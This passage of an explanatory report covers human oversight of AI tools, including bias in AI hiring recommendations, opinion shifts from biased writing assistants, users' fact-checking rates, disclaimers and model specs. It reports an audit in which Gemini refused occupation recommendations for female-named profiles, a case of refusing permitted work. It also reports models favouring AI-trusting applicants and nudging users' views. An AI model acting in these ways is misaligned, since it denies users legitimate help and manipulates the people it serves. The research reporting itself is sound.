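The widely quoted 90% is the share of shortlists with a White majority. Every valid shortlist contained three of the four qualified applicants, so a White majority meant both White applicants and one other. At 90%, each White applicant had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the other two had about a 55% chance. Without AI, each of the four had about a 75% chance.

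The moderate conditions are closer to what an employer would encounter, because the researchers based the size of the bias on how three real language models ranked résumés. Those models favoured White applicants about three-quarters of the time, and so did the participants who saw recommendations with that bias. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

The participants probably could not have done better. Someone in a severe round saw the AI recommend two qualified White applicants and pass over two others who were just as good. Neither recommendation was a mistake by itself, and one round was too little to reveal a pattern. The researchers had also told participants that the study was about efficiency and whether AI recommendations resembled people's.

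The University of Washington's (2025) summary suggests that even people who recognise the bias can't fully resist it, since participants followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time instead of nearly always. But they may have departed from the recommendations for other reasons. The participants who rated the recommendations as poor provide better evidence. When the AI always favoured the non-White group for high-status jobs, these participants were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority than they were without AI.

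Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing applicants. The test uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test first seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to select applicants who didn't fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

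Online recruits with four minutes and no stake in the result may not behave like professionals who know that a tool can discriminate. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 such professionals, who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each made 12 decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or loan each time. They earned more if, in an earlier session, an applicant they chose had done well at adding numbers or had repaid more money.

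About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both. The generic system favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Both systems were simple statistical models that graded each applicant and showed how much each characteristic counted. The researchers told people with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

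Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic system, professionals discriminated against women and Italians. They followed the two systems equally often, so knowing that one could discriminate did not make them more wary of it.

Participants didn't follow either system closely. Even when a system graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet the small influence on each decision was enough to reverse which gender had the advantage, so reviewers who often disagree with a tool may be less independent of it than they feel.

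Wilson and colleagues' participants followed the AI much more closely than those in the European experiment, probably because the applicants they reviewed were equally qualified, which left little else to base a decision on. The applicants in the European experiment differed in education, income and interview score. Neither group of reviewers removed the bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from its experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

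The experiment also shows why an employer shouldn't choose a tool on accuracy alone. The generic hiring model predicted performance correctly in 91% of cases and the fair one in 85%, so a buyer who compared only those figures would have picked the generic model, which discriminated.

### When the AI helps with the writing

A biased writing assistant can influence the person who is supposed to check it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that the researchers had set to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely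 to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and colleagues later ran two experiments with more than 2,500 people on questions such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a 1-to-5 scale than people who didn't. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

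The researchers also tried a disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, but people remained highly susceptible. Such a notice warns about mistakes, so it doesn't cover a constitutional argument against the death penalty.

The shift also occurred in people who accepted none of the suggestions. Their essays contained no AI text, so a colleague who reviewed only the AI-written parts would have had nothing to read. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before turning to AI.

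AI output can increase or reduce people's bias. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports an experiment in which people read character descriptions by GPT-3.5 and then chose traits for men and women. Descriptions that reinforced gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and descriptions that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern. An organisation could try to use this effect to counteract prejudice, but its staff would still be absorbing a slant that someone else had chosen.

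### What the study of bail judges measured

To support its warning about human oversight, Government Communications reports that when judges reviewed an algorithm's bail recommendations, "90% of human overrides actually introduced more bias rather than reduced it". The footnote cites a real study that found something else, an example of the citation errors described in the previous section.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 62 judges in a large US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. A points-based algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges could override it. The researchers compared the judges with the algorithm on misconduct, which meant that a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested again.

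A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, so the researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so they could estimate this from judges who released nearly everyone.

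They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The 90% figure counts judges rather than overrides, and it measures their accuracy, not bias.

Angelova and colleagues looked at racial fairness separately. They estimated the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, and found that about a third of the judges produced a smaller gap than the algorithm. That still isn't a good record for human oversight, but it doesn't support the claim that 90% of overrides add bias. An accurate sentence would be: "In one US city, 90% of judges who could override a bail algorithm made less accurate decisions than it did, and about a third produced smaller racial disparities."

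The 10% of judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were generally fairer too. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, which the algorithm didn't consider, while the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. An employer could therefore ask a reviewer who overrides a score to state what relevant information the tool lacked.

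### Changing only the name

Checking whether a tool treats groups differently requires giving it applications that differ only in the applicant's group. Researchers have tested language models this way for several years. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes an audit by Wilson and Caliskan in which models preferred résumés with White-associated names to those with Black-associated names in 85% of tests.

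The same design works for characteristics other than race. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) tested whether models favour applicants who trust AI. The researchers started with 2,484 real résumés and kept the 566 that had a suitable self-introduction and didn't mention AI. They then had a language model rewrite only the self-introduction to express either trust in AI or a more sceptical view. They kept the tone professional in both versions, because a model might otherwise have marked down the sceptics for sounding negative.

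An employer could test a tool like Sarah's as follows:

1. Choose the groups, the outcome and the largest acceptable gap before seeing any results.
2. Take a large set of realistic applications for the jobs the tool will handle.
3. Make copies that differ only in the name or another sign of the group. Use several names for each group, in case the tool reacts to one particular name.
4. Run every copy separately, with the same prompt and settings that hiring managers use.
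5. Compare how often the tool selects each group, and count refusals. In one audit that *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes, Gemini refused to recommend occupations for any profile with a female name.
6. Calculate whether chance could explain the gap.

Suppose the tool selects 50% of applications with names from group A and 42% of those with names from group B. The employer used different applications for the two groups and assigned the names at random, so the groups are independent. The usual test divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect:

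z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applications, and p is the overall selection rate, which is 46%. With 200 applications in each group,

z = 0.08 / √(0.46 × 0.54 × 2/200) ≈ 1.6

By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because an unbiased tool would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. The same rates give a much clearer result with 1,000 applications in each group.

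| Applications in each group | z | Chance of a gap this large from an unbiased tool | 95% confidence interval for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.6 | 11% | −2 to 18 points |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 0.03% | 4 to 12 points |

The smaller test doesn't show that the tool is unbiased, because its result is consistent with both no bias and an 18-point gap. The employer would need about 600 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of eight points.

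It can manage with fewer by running each application twice, once under each name. Suppose it does this with 200 applications, and the tool selects 100 of them under the group A name and 84 under the group B name. The gap is again eight points. But suppose the tool changed its decision on only 24 applications, and 20 of those changes favoured the group A name. An unbiased tool's changes would split roughly evenly. The test for pairs uses only the applications where the decision changed:

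z = (20 − 4) / √(20 + 4) ≈ 3.3

That is strong evidence from the same number of applications, because each one is compared with itself. The advantage is smaller if the tool is erratic. If it had changed its decision on 100 applications, 58 in favour of group A and 42 in favour of group B, z would be only 1.6.

A statistically significant gap may still be too small to matter. With 100,000 applications in each group, a gap of half a percentage point could be significant. An employer that tests for many groups is also more likely to get a false alarm. Ten independent tests of an unbiased tool have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result, so the employer should use a stricter threshold, as Wilson and colleagues did, or repeat the test on new applications.

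Comparing real applicants from the two groups can't replace the test, because their qualifications may differ. A gap between the groups might have a legitimate cause, and equal rates could hide bias against a better-qualified group.

A tool that never receives applicants' names could still be influenced by other details that signal race. Wilson and colleagues added student and heritage associations to their résumés because names don't always signal race clearly. The test should therefore include copies that change those details too.

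### Who can run the test

Sarah can't do this as part of reviewing her applications. If she has ten applicants from each group, a gap of eight percentage points is less than one person. She also can't tell whether other hiring managers' results show a gap in the same direction.

The team that manages the tool is in a better position, because it can run thousands of applications with the real prompt and see results from every department. It needs somebody who can do the statistics and somebody who knows the jobs well enough to write realistic applications. Government Communications recommends teams that combine data scientists with social and behavioural researchers. Lawyers or equality specialists should help decide which groups to test and how large a gap between them is acceptable.

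An employer that buys a tool can ask the supplier for its test results and for a contract that lets the employer run its own tests. The supplier's results may not hold for a different job or prompt. A small employer might have to pay an outside auditor, and if it can't afford one, it has no good evidence that the scores are fair. In a Brookings article, researchers behind the hiring experiment call for financial support for AI impact assessments.

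Testing the tool alone misses any bias that hiring managers add, so the employer should also compare selection rates before and after the managers' review. If the tool selects 50% of group A and 42% of group B, and the final shortlists include 52% and 40%, the managers have widened the gap from 8 to 12 percentage points. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, lists audits after decisions as a form of human oversight. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regular monitoring for bias and clear guidelines on when to override the AI, which the professionals they interviewed had asked for.

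Sarah can still help by recording why she changed a score and reporting rationales that look odd, which gives the team cases to investigate. The same professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, so she may need explicit permission to object.

The team also needs the authority to suspend the tool. The employer should decide how large a gap is acceptable before the test, because whoever bought the tool will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

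## How often people check and whether warnings change it

An employer can publish good procedures for checking facts and bias without knowing whether anybody follows them. Chat logs provide some evidence of how people ordinarily behave, because they contain what people typed after reading an answer.

### What people type after an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 cases in which a chatbot answered and the user replied. Some came from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity conversations that people had shared publicly, and the rest came from ChatGPT users who had opted in to a research collection. The newest conversations dated from October 2025. A language model sorted the replies and identified 368,644 cases in which the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user had engaged with it.

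Biswas and Lin labelled a reply "checking" if the user asked for evidence, an explanation or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" They labelled it "challenging" if the user disputed the answer or proposed a correction, and "accepting" if the user carried on. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 cases.

The share of answers that people verified could be much lower or higher than this. Someone who only asks the same chatbot "Are you sure?" counts as checking. Someone who confirms the answer on an official website and then types her next request counts as accepting, because the logs don't show whether people clicked on sources or looked anything up elsewhere.

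Biswas and Lin also could only study answers that got a reply, which usually excludes the last answer in a conversation. Their data includes about 98,000 conversations, so the study may leave out nearly that many answers, including many that people went on to use. Nithya's would be one of them, because she pasted the text into her briefing and had no reason to reply.

The labels are reasonably good as far as anyone has tested them. One person reviewed 200 replies that the model had labelled as checking and 200 it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively. Nobody measured how many checking or challenging replies the model missed.

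People question chatbots a lot in some conversations and hardly at all in others. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers in the tenth with the most questioning. About 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help were in that group, compared with 12% of those seeking information and 5% of those about writing. Part of the reason may be that faulty code often fails when someone runs it, which makes errors easier to notice than false sentences in an essay.

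Questioning one answer doesn't seem to make people much more likely to question the next. Users challenged an answer 24.6 percentage points more often if they had challenged the previous one than if they had accepted it. But about three-quarters of that gap remained when the researchers shuffled the order of the exchanges within each conversation, so most of it comes from differences between conversations, such as the task, the chatbot or the user.

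Biswas and Lin also used software to see what the chatbots' answers gave people to check. It flagged 31.9% of the answers as invoking an outside authority, such as research or experts, but found a web address in only 1.33%. Some of the flagged answers were false positives, and a small audit suggests that the share correctly flagged is nearer 21%. Answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to include a web address.

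The 1.33% almost certainly understates how often users could see a source, because it counts only the web addresses in the exported conversations, and exporting lost some of them. In the records from Perplexity, a search tool, about 40% of answers with citation-like wording had no source attached.

### Finished documents get fewer questions

Anthropic (2026) found that people question its chatbot, Claude, less when the chatbot produces a finished piece of work. The company's *AI Fluency Index* used AI classifiers to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. About 12% produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. The table shows how much more or less common certain behaviours were in those conversations than in the rest.

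| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 points |

These users gave more instructions and evaluated the result less, at least in the chat. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look finished, so people question it less. It also gives two less worrying explanations. Accuracy may matter less for some of these tasks, such as designing a user interface, and people may check the work outside the chat, by testing a program or showing a draft to a colleague.

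The second explanation is more plausible for programs than for briefings, because a programmer usually has to run code to use it, whereas Nithya could use her briefing without testing anything. An office that wants to know whether its staff are checking less would need to look at documents separately from code.

Anthropic also found that users who built on Claude's earlier replies were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who accepted the first response and moved on. It recommends longer conversations partly for this reason. The comparison only weakly supports that advice, because a longer conversation gives people more chances to show any behavior Anthropic counted. More demanding tasks could also lead to both longer conversations and more questions.

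### What people say about their own checking

Surveys can cover what happens outside the chat, but they depend on people's memory and honesty. In a survey by Lee and colleagues, knowledge workers reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI. They may have thought less, or they may have checked a familiar kind of answer so quickly that they didn't remember it as effort.

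A small survey shows how misleading such reports can be. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to read short passages of advice about finance, health and AI. Some passages had a disclaimer in ordinary type, some had one in bold or in a banner at the top, and some had none. After each passage, participants rated how much the disclaimer influenced their opinion, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly).

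The average influence rating was 3.40 for the bold disclaimer and 3.12 for passages with no disclaimer. The position of the disclaimer made no statistically significant difference. But people reported a moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer, so this measure could hardly have detected an effect of position.

Experiments that record behaviour are more trustworthy than people's own accounts of how often they check. In the study by Kim and colleagues, for instance, most people never clicked on a source.

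### Testing the usual warning

ChatGPT shows users a notice that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested this kind of notice in a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students.

Each student read three descriptions of patients and chose between two possible diagnoses. The student then saw feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, which always disagreed with the student's choice and explained why the other diagnosis was correct. One group saw a prominent warning with the feedback that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", and the other group saw no warning. Everyone could then change their diagnosis.

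Students made a change 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 means no difference. The trial found no sign that the warning worked, but it was too small to rule out that the warning halved or doubled the rate of changes. Given a rate of 15.3% without a warning, the interval corresponds to a rate of roughly 8% to 32% with one.

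An effect was also hard to find among the students because they already gave the AI's advice little weight. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier experiments on advice. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's credibility was already too low for a warning to reduce it much. A warning could have a larger effect on a patient or an analyst who trusts the chatbot.

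The trial also couldn't show whether a warning helps people catch errors. The researchers deliberately included signs of both diagnoses in each case, so neither the feedback nor a student who followed it was clearly wrong. To measure error detection, they would have needed advice that was sometimes definitely right and sometimes definitely wrong.

Among the students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who did not. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). If the difference is real, the warning may have made students think more about advice they were going to reject anyway.

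Blanchard and colleagues review a study by Spearing and colleagues (2025) that did use false information. Measures that drew attention to the AI as the source made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the particular falsehoods they had read.

The disclaimer in the co-writing experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues was no more successful at protecting people from a biased assistant.

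Even a warning that reduces overreliance may not be an improvement. Suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and people accept 90% of both. If a warning lowered that to 70% of both, they would accept 14 wrong answers instead of 18, but they would also reject 24 right answers instead of 8. A test of a warning therefore also has to measure how many right answers people reject.

Bo and colleagues (2025) gave 400 people advice from a language model on problems from the LSAT, an entrance test for US law schools, and on estimating quantities. They compared a disclaimer, highlighting, and advice that implied the answer without stating it, so that people had to work it out. They measured overreliance, appropriate reliance and whether people's confidence matched their results.

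Blanchard and colleagues include this experiment in their June 2026 review, along with the two on warnings by Kıyak and by Spearing. They conclude that general warnings are among the easiest for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

Some researchers suspect that disclaimers can make people trust AI more. One participant in Todkar's small survey said the disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. The hypothesis is worth testing, but a few such comments don't show that this happens often.

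### Warnings about particular errors

A warning on every answer can't help people decide which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. The table compares a warning on every answer with two ways of flagging only 200 answers.

| Where the warning appears | Wrong answers among those flagged | Wrong answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| On every answer | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | – |
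| On 200 answers at random | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| On 200 answers the model is unsure of | 70 of 200 (35%) | 30 of 800 (about 4%) |

The last row assumes that the model's uncertainty predicts its errors fairly well. An employee with time to check 200 answers would then see 70 wrong ones, compared with about 20 if she chose at random. She still shouldn't assume that the other 800 are safe, because about 30 of them, or nearly 4%, would be wrong. In the earlier example, where an error cost £2,000, checking was worthwhile at any error rate above about 2%.

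An organisation can also warn people about the kinds of task a tool tends to fail at. Cabrera and colleagues tested such warnings in 2023 with the AI systems of the time. According to Blanchard and colleagues, descriptions of where a system tended to fail helped people verify errors and rely on the system appropriately in three fields.

For Nithya's office, such a notice might name the error and the check: "This tool often gives outdated dates for laws that have recently changed. Open the current version before you cite one." The office would need to sample its own outputs to know that the warning was true, and do so again when the supplier changed the model. Staff might also stop checking whatever the notice doesn't mention.

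A model's output can also indicate uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that when a language model's explanations matched its internal confidence, such as the probability it assigns to an answer, the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy narrowed. This should help people choose which answers to check, but they still have to check them.

Blanchard and colleagues describe other cues that have changed people's behaviour, including highlighting the words a model is least confident about and stating that no source data exist. They doubt that many organisations will choose to add such cues to their own chatbots. They also note that none of the studies they reviewed compared error-prone kinds of content with safer ones, so nobody yet knows how much attention people pay to that difference without being prompted.

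In ordinary conversations, users check or challenge a chatbot's answer only slightly more often when it expresses uncertainty. Biswas and Lin found that for these answers, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. Increases of that size would raise the combined rate of checking and challenging from its average of 28.7% to about 30%.

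Both ratios were almost a quarter higher when the chatbot suggested that the user check or confirm something, which would bring the combined rate to about 33%. The suggestion itself may not have caused the increase, because chatbots may suggest a check when an answer is weak, and users might have questioned a weak answer anyway.

In conversations about technical problems, users responded to a chatbot's expressions of uncertainty by asking more questions and disputing fewer answers.

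### What developers tell their models to say

Most people don't read an employer's policy while using a chatbot, so the chatbot's own wording may be their only reminder to check its output. Developers try to control that wording through training and written instructions.

OpenAI publishes its intentions in a document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". They should be more explicit when the stakes are high, and put the caveat near the part of the answer it concerns. OpenAI gives a ranking of outcomes, from best to worst:

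1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The ranking doesn't say how sure a model has to be before it drops the hedge. That depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −2 points, and the model has a probability p of being right. The expected scores are

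- confident answer: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2
- hedged answer: 0.8p − (1 − p) = 1.8p − 1
- no answer: 0

A hedged answer is better than no answer if p is above 56%, and better than a confident answer if p is below 83%. If wrong answers do ten times as much harm, both limits rise.

| | Ordinary stakes | Wrong answers ten times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Give no answer | below 56% | below 93% |
| Give a hedged answer | 56% to 83% | 93% to 98% |
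| Give a confident answer | above 83% | above 98% |

The points are invented, but any similar set gives the same pattern. That pattern explains why OpenAI wants more caution on serious subjects, where a model that is 90% sure shouldn't sound certain. The policy also assumes that a hedge makes some people check the answer or hold back from using it. Otherwise, a hedged wrong answer would be no better than a confident one.

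OpenAI's models are supposed to express uncertainty with phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" by default, and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. These phrases sound natural, but one reader may take "I think" to mean 60% sure and another 90%. A user deciding what to check can ask for a rough probability or, as Anthropic suggests, tell the chatbot to say what it is uncertain about. Users gave instructions about how Claude should interact with them in only 30% of the conversations Anthropic studied.

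OpenAI also wants models to give rounded figures when they are uncertain of a number. For example, a model asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age should answer "over 100" or "100-150" rather than 127. If models follow this instruction, a round number is a weak sign that the figure is uncertain.

OpenAI asks its assistant to answer legal, medical and financial questions with information, but without definitive professional advice. The answer should include a short disclaimer that the assistant isn't a professional, a recommendation to consult one, or both. A disclaimer isn't enough by itself. In an example where a user asks whether to buy a company's stock, OpenAI rejects a reply that disclaims expertise and lists some general factors, and prefers one that also explains the case for index funds and offers to look up analysts' reports.

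OpenAI updated the document in August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In March 2026, OpenAI also announced that GPT-5.3 Instant, a model for everyday use in ChatGPT, would give fewer unnecessary caveats, partly in response to user feedback.

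Anthropic takes a similar view of excessive caution. In *Claude's Constitution*, the company's description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) reject "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated" among the document's standards of honesty. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure, so the standard rules out both false confidence and needless doubt.

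Askell and colleagues also explain why they avoid rules such as always recommending professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. They fear that training Claude to follow such a rule even when it doesn't serve the person might teach it that covering itself matters more than meeting people's needs, and that this lesson could affect its behaviour elsewhere. An employer might recognise the problem from disclaimers that its staff write mainly to avoid blame.

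The two companies therefore largely agree that models should express doubt only where it is useful. However, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target rather than a claim about how models already behave, and Askell and colleagues likewise warn that Claude may not always match their ideals. A model also has to detect gaps in its knowledge before it can warn people about them, and Artificial Analysis' tests of factual recall show that some leading models still often guess when they lack the answer.

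### The decline of medical disclaimers

Counts of the warnings in medical answers help show how these intentions work in practice. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 patients' questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They submitted each question three times and looked for statements that the model wasn't a medical professional or couldn't give medical advice.

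Such disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the only model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. Two of the four 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gave none.

The frequency of early disclaimers varied by topic. In 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety and interactions of medicines.

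In O'Donnell's MIT Technology Review article, *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may drop disclaimers to win trust as they compete for users. Sharma and colleagues found that the models that interpreted medical images more accurately also gave fewer disclaimers, so developers might instead have thought the disclaimers less necessary. The companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell why disclaimers declined.

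Sharma and colleagues deliberately excluded advice to see a doctor from their count because it doesn't state the model's own limitations, so the fall to 0.97% doesn't mean that chatbots stopped giving that advice. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues counted it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026). They gave four models 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional.

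Both studies tested Grok 3. It gave no disclaimers by Sharma and colleagues' definition, yet Reis and colleagues found that 89% of its answers included advice to see a professional, in some cases urgently. The definition probably accounts for most of the contrast, although the questions also differed, since Sharma and colleagues included some about medicines and test results.

Figures from other studies vary widely. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, chatbots included disclaimers in 82.8% of their answers to written questions but only 28% of their answers about images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every answer to a written question and in none of their answers about images. Each chatbot answered only five questions about images, so the 28% figure is rough.

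Disclaimer rates for answers about medical images can differ greatly even between models with the same name. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in answers about mammograms from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o gave disclaimers in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy. The model version, the wording of the question and the definition of a disclaimer could all have contributed to the difference. No single percentage describes how often patients see disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor", although these clearly became rarer in Sharma and colleagues' tests.

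Sharma and colleagues consider the decline dangerous and want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. The experiments on general warnings give little reason to expect that restoring a standard disclaimer would make people check more. But they didn't test worried patients, who may trust a chatbot more than medical students do and know less about its faults.

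Adapting the warning to the case is a better idea, and models already do this to some extent. Reis and colleagues found that all four models gave stronger advice to see a professional when the symptoms were more urgent. But a chatbot isn't necessarily wrong when the case is serious. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested answers about ten invented eye emergencies. DeepSeek R1's disclaimers were almost unrelated to how often its answers were potentially harmful, so patients couldn't have used them to tell which answers were risky.

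In Reis and colleagues' study, about a third of the patients had symptoms for which online advice was enough at first. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 still told most of these patients to see a professional, without adding a condition such as worsening symptoms.

OpenAI's example of a good medical answer is more useful. The user feels dizzy after standing up quickly, and the answer explains the likely cause and how to prevent it. It then advises seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe, which gives the user specific symptoms to watch for.

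## Training people to check and requiring them to think first

An organisation can train its staff to find mistakes in AI output, which a notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't do. It can also change the order of the work so that people have to form their own view before accepting the AI's.

### Trained physicians with flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside the usual medical resources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers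 had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on each case with an error. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, so the effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

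Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from good advice that the second group missed, rather than harm from following errors. The trial does show that physicians remained vulnerable to ChatGPT's errors after 20 hours of training, even though using it was optional.

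### What training changes

Much shorter lessons can change what people say they will do. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, randomly assigned Australian adults to an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, images with similar content, or neither. The analysis included 592 people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had no university education.

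| Average score | Animation | Images | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1 to 5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The lessons made people less willing to ask higher-risk questions, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom, but not lower-risk ones, such as what a blood test measures.

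But these are intentions, and Ayre and colleagues caution that people may not act on them. The participants also had to spend a set time with the material, unlike people scrolling past it on social media. And the trial measured which questions people would ask, so it doesn't show whether they would notice a wrong answer.

Few experiments vary training and then measure what people do with wrong answers. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people complete ranking tasks about survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Participants did this before and after training on either general prompting or sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. People's own mistakes spread into the AI's answers, which made both the advice and the final rankings worse. Training reduced the direct copying of wrong rankings and so improved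 the advice, but it didn't stop the mistakes from spreading. Everyone received training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The experiment is also stronger evidence about how to get better answers from an AI than about how to catch bad ones.

Other results are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that an AI literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a chatbot in a science task. It cites 2025 research by Aru in which a short course did not reduce overreliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. Both results could be right, because regulating one's use of a chatbot is a broader skill than rejecting a wrong answer.

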